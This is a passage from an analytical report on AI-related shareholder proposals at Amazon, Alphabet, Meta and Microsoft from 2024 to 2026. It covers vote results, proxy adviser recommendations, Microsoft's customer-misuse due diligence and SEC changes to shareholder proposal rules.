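The committee proposal received 9.7% of the vote at Amazon, and the charter change received 7.4% at Alphabet. The founders' votes again distort the comparison. Excluding insiders' votes, support was about 19% at Alphabet and about 11% at Amazon. Glass Lewis had supported Trillium's request and opposed the AFL-CIO's. ISS's recommendations on the two proposals are not public.

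The usual objection to board-oversight proposals is that directors know best how to divide their own work. Cavé and colleagues write that most investors see such requests as overly prescriptive, and suggest this as a likely reason for the low support. Alphabet's board similarly says in its *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) that it is reluctant to support any shareholder proposals that "seek to micromanage the company".

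Trillium replied that investors could not tell who was responsible. In its statement, published in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), it said it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between the AI Principles and Alphabet's financial goals. Jonas Kron of Trillium also pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 before he returned within days, as a reminder that board oversight "matters enormously when it comes to AI". The fund manager EdenTree thought the change would only put in writing what the audit committee already did. (PRI lists EdenTree's comment under the misinformation proposal, but it plainly describes Trillium's.) If EdenTree was right, the request was hardly intrusive but would also have changed little.

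The ballots suggest that these requests lost votes because of their form. At Alphabet, the charter change received 0.93 billion votes and the misinformation report 2.22 billion, so at least 58% of the votes for the report came from shares that did not support the charter change, although Glass Lewis had recommended both. Amazon's ballot contained two further requests for new board committees, on public policy and on the financial impact of the company's policy positions, which won 6.6% and 0.6% respectively. The AI committee received more support than either of these, but much less than either of the human rights reports.

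In 2025 Amazon's shareholders voted on a less prescriptive version, which asked for an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees oversaw the human rights risks of AI and left the directors to decide what to change, if anything. According to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, it won 10.3% of the vote, barely more than the committee proposal had. Prescriptiveness therefore can't fully explain the committee proposal's low support, although support for AI proposals in general had also fallen by 2025.

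SHARE submitted the charter request to Alphabet again in 2026, on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. In a statement reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filers objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the duties of its audit committee and its risk committee in October 2025. They added that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had each given a board committee responsibility for AI, which makes the request harder to dismiss as unusual. The board replied that it had enough technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee that October. This reply addresses risk oversight in general but not the filers' complaint about human rights.

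Support halved to 3.7%. The insiders' share of the votes had hardly changed since 2024, so outside support must have roughly halved too. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) attributes the result to investors' reluctance to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggests that some investors worry about overloading audit committees. Alphabet can probably exclude a third attempt, because this was the second vote on the subject in three years and support was far below the 15% then required.

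At Amazon's 2026 meeting, Joan Morris, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, asked the company to set up an advisory council on AI and automation made up mainly of hourly and frontline workers. Support was even lower, at 0.001% according to Glass Lewis. Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* reports that Morris made her proposal from the floor of the meeting. Most large investors vote by proxy beforehand, so the figure doesn't indicate how they would have voted had the proposal been on the printed ballot.

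## December 2024 to December 2026: data use, misuse by customers and falling support

Microsoft shareholders voted again on the AI misinformation proposal on 10 December 2024. Support fell to 18.7% by Microsoft's official count, from 21.2% a year earlier, even though Glass Lewis had changed its advice from against to for. A new proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative non-profit in Virginia, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of improper use of outside data in building AI. It won 36.2%, the highest support for an AI proposal at the four companies since Amazon's facial recognition vote in May 2023.

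### The AI data-sourcing proposals

NLPC's request had almost the same form as Arjuna's. According to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, NLPC asked for an annual report on the risks to Microsoft and the public from "unethical or improper usage of external data", what the company does about those risks, and how it measures whether its steps work.

NLPC had stronger evidence than Arjuna, though. It could cite the New York Times's copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, while Arjuna had no lawsuit against Microsoft to cite in 2023. NLPC also objected to Recall, a planned Windows feature that takes searchable screenshots of whatever a user does. In *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024), a memo to shareholders, NLPC added that EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue that year was $245 billion,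 so the maximum fine would be nearly $10 billion. Much of the memo dealt with Microsoft's links to the US government, which are less relevant to where training data comes from.

Microsoft's board opposed all six shareholder proposals on the ballot, citing existing programmes and safeguards, GeekWire reported. Glass Lewis's *Proxy Paper* (2024) gives brief and nearly identical reasons for supporting the two requests, saying that more information would help shareholders understand the risks or how Microsoft manages them. ISS's recommendations on the two requests are not public. NLPC (2024) announced Glass Lewis's support without giving ISS's position, but ISS may not have issued its report by then.

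| Request at Microsoft, December 2024 | Glass Lewis | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| AI data sourcing | For | 36.2% |
| Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | Against | 32.0% |
| AI misinformation | For | 18.7% |
| Risks of developing military weapons | For | 15.3% |
| AI for oil and gas production | Against | 9.7% |
| Investing in Bitcoin | Against | 0.5% |

Glass Lewis's advice explains little of this. It supported requests that won 15% and 36%, and opposed one that won 32%.

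NLPC submitted the data request again in December 2025 in nearly the same words, and support fell to 13.4%. NLPC (2025) said at the meeting that Microsoft had made "minimal changes" to its AI reporting since the first vote. If so, better disclosure can't explain the fall, but NLPC had an interest in describing the changes as minimal.

Microsoft (2025) lists 0.68 billion votes in favour of this proposal, compared with 1.80 billion in 2024. The difference is 15% of Microsoft's shares. Vanguard, the largest holder, owned about 9% in late 2024, so at least two of the biggest fund managers, or many smaller ones, must have changed their votes. A change in ISS's or Glass Lewis's advice could shift many funds' votes at once, but neither firm's 2025 recommendation on the proposal is public.

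Nothing similar happened at Meta or Alphabet. Glass Lewis reports results for the same request at both companies in 2025 and 2026. The table's lower estimate of outside support assumes that every outside share voted. The higher estimate assumes that outside shareholders left about as many votes unused as in 2024.

| Data-sourcing vote | Total support | Approximate outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | 36.2% | 36% |
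| Meta, spring 2025 | 9.9% | 25–32% |
| Alphabet, spring 2025 | 12.4% | 26–32% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | 13.4% | 13% |
| Meta, spring 2026 | 10.2% | 26–33% |
| Alphabet, spring 2026 | 12.3% | 26–32% |

Investors in general had therefore not lost interest in the subject. The cause was probably something particular to Microsoft or to that meeting.

All three companies can now probably exclude the request, since each has held two votes on it and support was below 15% in the latest. At Microsoft, few shareholders still wanted the report. At Meta, on the higher estimate, the request would have needed about 48% of the votes cast by outside shareholders to reach 15% overall.

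The AI proposal with the most support at Amazon in 2026 was a request for the company to explain how data centres and AI would affect its ability to meet its emissions targets. It won 18.4% of the vote, down from 20.1% in 2025. Similar requests won 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta, but support at both companies was close to Amazon's when their founders' votes are excluded.

### Misuse by Microsoft's customers

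Microsoft's December 2025 ballot also included a proposal on human rights due diligence, which asked the board to assess how effectively the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' use of its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or the laws of war. Fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million in shares filed it on 1 July 2025, according to *Risky Business* (2025), the filers' case to investors.

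Most of the filers' supporting statement, in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, concerned Israel. They cited reports that Israel had used Microsoft's AI and cloud services in attacks on Palestinian civilians. Microsoft had already responded that an internal review and an outside firm had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI or its Azure cloud service to target or harm people in Gaza. The filers objected that Microsoft had not named the firm, described the assessments or defined "harm". They also quoted its admission that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. Their other example was China, where start-ups from a Microsoft programme had later worked with the police in Xinjiang. They were less specific about the financial risk, mentioning legal exposure, employee protests and a boycott without estimating the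 cost.

Events after the filing strengthened the filers' case that Microsoft's checks did not work. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's technology to surveil Palestinian civilians. According to GeekWire, Microsoft found evidence that supported the report and cut off the unit's access to some Azure services in September. Microsoft's first review had missed this misuse. The company had not strictly contradicted itself, because its earlier finding was about targeting and harm.

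JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with ADL, campaigned against the proposal. ADL (2025) called it a "single-country, single-conflict political campaign" aligned with the movement to boycott Israel, and JLens said the proposal had nothing to do with shareholder value. ADL's objection is partly right, since most of the examples were about Israel, but the request itself named no country and would have covered all customers. JLens's objection is harder to accept because Microsoft had already restricted a customer's access over misuse.

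On 25 November, Glass Lewis recommended that shareholders vote against the proposal. On 30 November, five days before the meeting, ISS recommended that they vote for it. GeekWire described ISS's recommendation as rare support for a first-time filing. Neither firm's reasons are public. In May 2024, ISS had opposed the similar proposal at Amazon, where ADL had raised much the same objections. One clear difference is that Microsoft had by then confirmed part of the allegation, and ISS's Benchmark policy takes significant controversies into account.

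On 5 December the proposal won 26.3% of the vote, with Norway's sovereign wealth fund among its supporters. Holders of another 108 million shares abstained, more than on any other shareholder proposal that day. The proposal about data centres in countries with poor human rights records won 27.5%, down more than four percentage points from 2024.

Microsoft completed a second review in June 2026 and announced stricter human rights checks on its work with national security agencies, according to *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026), a German news report. The filers were not satisfied. They complain in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that Microsoft's summary:

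- does not explain how it investigated;
- does not say whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza;
- sets no deadlines for the promised changes.

Shareholders are due to vote on the request again on 8 December 2026, and the text published by IPJC (2026) has the same wording as before. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, is the lead filer, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million in shares. The filers now also cite reports that the US immigration agency ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as a campaign about one country.

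ISS's recommendation for this vote is not public. ISS will probably advise clients who use its Sustainability policy to vote in favour, because that policy now lists surveillance in conflict zones among the risks of AI. The Benchmark recommendation is harder to predict. The proposal needs 15% of the vote to be sure of qualifying for another ballot under the current rules.

### How far has support fallen?

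Glass Lewis puts average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The eight AI votes at those companies in spring 2024, described above, ranged from 7.4% to 19.1% and averaged about 15%. Glass Lewis's 2024 figure is higher than all eight, so the firm must have included other proposals or calculated the average differently. It says it counts proposals "both directly and indirectly related" to AI, which could include requests that Cavé and colleagues left out. If the 2024 average was 15%, support still fell by 2025, but by about five points instead of nearly twelve.

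The change in average support from 2025 to 2026 also depends on which proposals reached the ballot. Support for the data-sourcing request barely changed at Meta or Alphabet, and support for Amazon's climate request fell by less than two percentage points. The 2026 average probably includes the 0.001% support for a workers' advisory council, which was proposed from the floor at Amazon. If Glass Lewis counted ten proposals, excluding that one would raise the average from 7.6% to 8.4%.

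ISS found a milder decline across US companies in its review of 2022 to mid-2025, summarised by Mishra. It concluded that support for AI-related proposals had fallen along with support for environmental and social proposals in general but that, excluding the few AI proposals on environmental matters, the fall was smaller. ISS also counted all proposals at companies where AI is a core part of the business, even those that did not mention AI, so its results are not directly comparable with Glass Lewis's.

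In the wider market, by contrast, average support for shareholder proposals on all subjects rose to 27.9% in 2026, according to data from the voting services company Broadridge reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Fewer proposals reached a vote, so the rise may partly reflect the loss of weaker ones.

### One share, one vote

Shareholders gave much more support to proposals to end the founders' extra votes. In 2026, requests for one vote per share won 26.5% at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. With their extra votes, the founders held 60.8% and 52.9% of the voting power, enough to defeat the requests on their own. If they voted all their shares against and every outside share was voted, about two thirds of outside votes at each company were in favour. The proportion would be higher if some outside shares were not voted.

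The AI proposals would have failed even if every share had carried one vote. Outside support for the data-sourcing request was at most about a third. A majority of outside shareholders supported the 2024 misinformation proposal at Meta, but counting each Class B share once instead of ten times gives it only 43.9%, because Mark Zuckerberg's stake would still have been large enough to defeat it. That result would have put much more pressure on the board than the official 16.7%.

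### A narrower route to the ballot

The SEC has also made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 its staff issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, which said they would again judge whether a social issue was significant to the particular company, not just to society. Mishra cites the bulletin as one reason fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote that season, though the number of AI-related proposals did not fall.

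Manifest (2025) reported that Microsoft left a proposal for an independent board chair off its 2025 ballot without the SEC's agreement, because SEC staff had not answered its request to exclude it before the US government shut down on 1 October. In November the staff said they would stop answering most such requests for the season.

Amazon's record shows how much this can matter. In 2025 it sought to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Staff might have agreed with Amazon on some of the seven, but the filers could no longer get a ruling without going to court. Meta sought no exclusions in 2026, and Alphabet sought one, as it had in 2025.

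The SEC's plan to rescind Rule 14a-8 (release 34-106383, 16 September 2026) would go much further. Companies would no longer have to print shareholder proposals, and filers' rights would depend on state law and company bylaws, which boards can often change without a vote. According to a summary by McRitchie, who opposes the plan, the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that ending it would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal.

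A second change would let management use shareholders' proxies to vote on proposals left off its ballot, unless those shareholders ticked a box to refuse. Management could then cast those votes against a proposal that a filer raised from the floor.

Opponents reply that the SEC counted the rule's costs but put no value on its benefits. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% abnormal return on the company's shares. This is weak support for AI proposals, because the finding concerns governance proposals that passed, while the AI proposals described here mostly asked for reports and all failed. Evidence of benefits also cannot settle whether the SEC had the authority to make the rule. Comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season.

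Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from NLPC, a conservative group that also filed the request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). The Catholic order and its allies may also need this right if they want a third vote on misuse by Microsoft's customers.

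### Pressure on the advisers

ISS and Glass Lewis also face government pressure. On 11 December 2025, six days after the Microsoft vote, President Trump signed an executive order, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, directing the SEC to review its rules on the firms and the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether they had broken competition law. The order was about environmental and diversity policies in general, and nothing links it to ISS's advice on AI.

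Large asset managers now do their own research, which puts commercial pressure on proxy advisers. Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that in 2027 it would replace its single standard set of voting recommendations with a choice of perspectives for clients. Filers of AI proposals would then no longer have one Glass Lewis recommendation to publicise.
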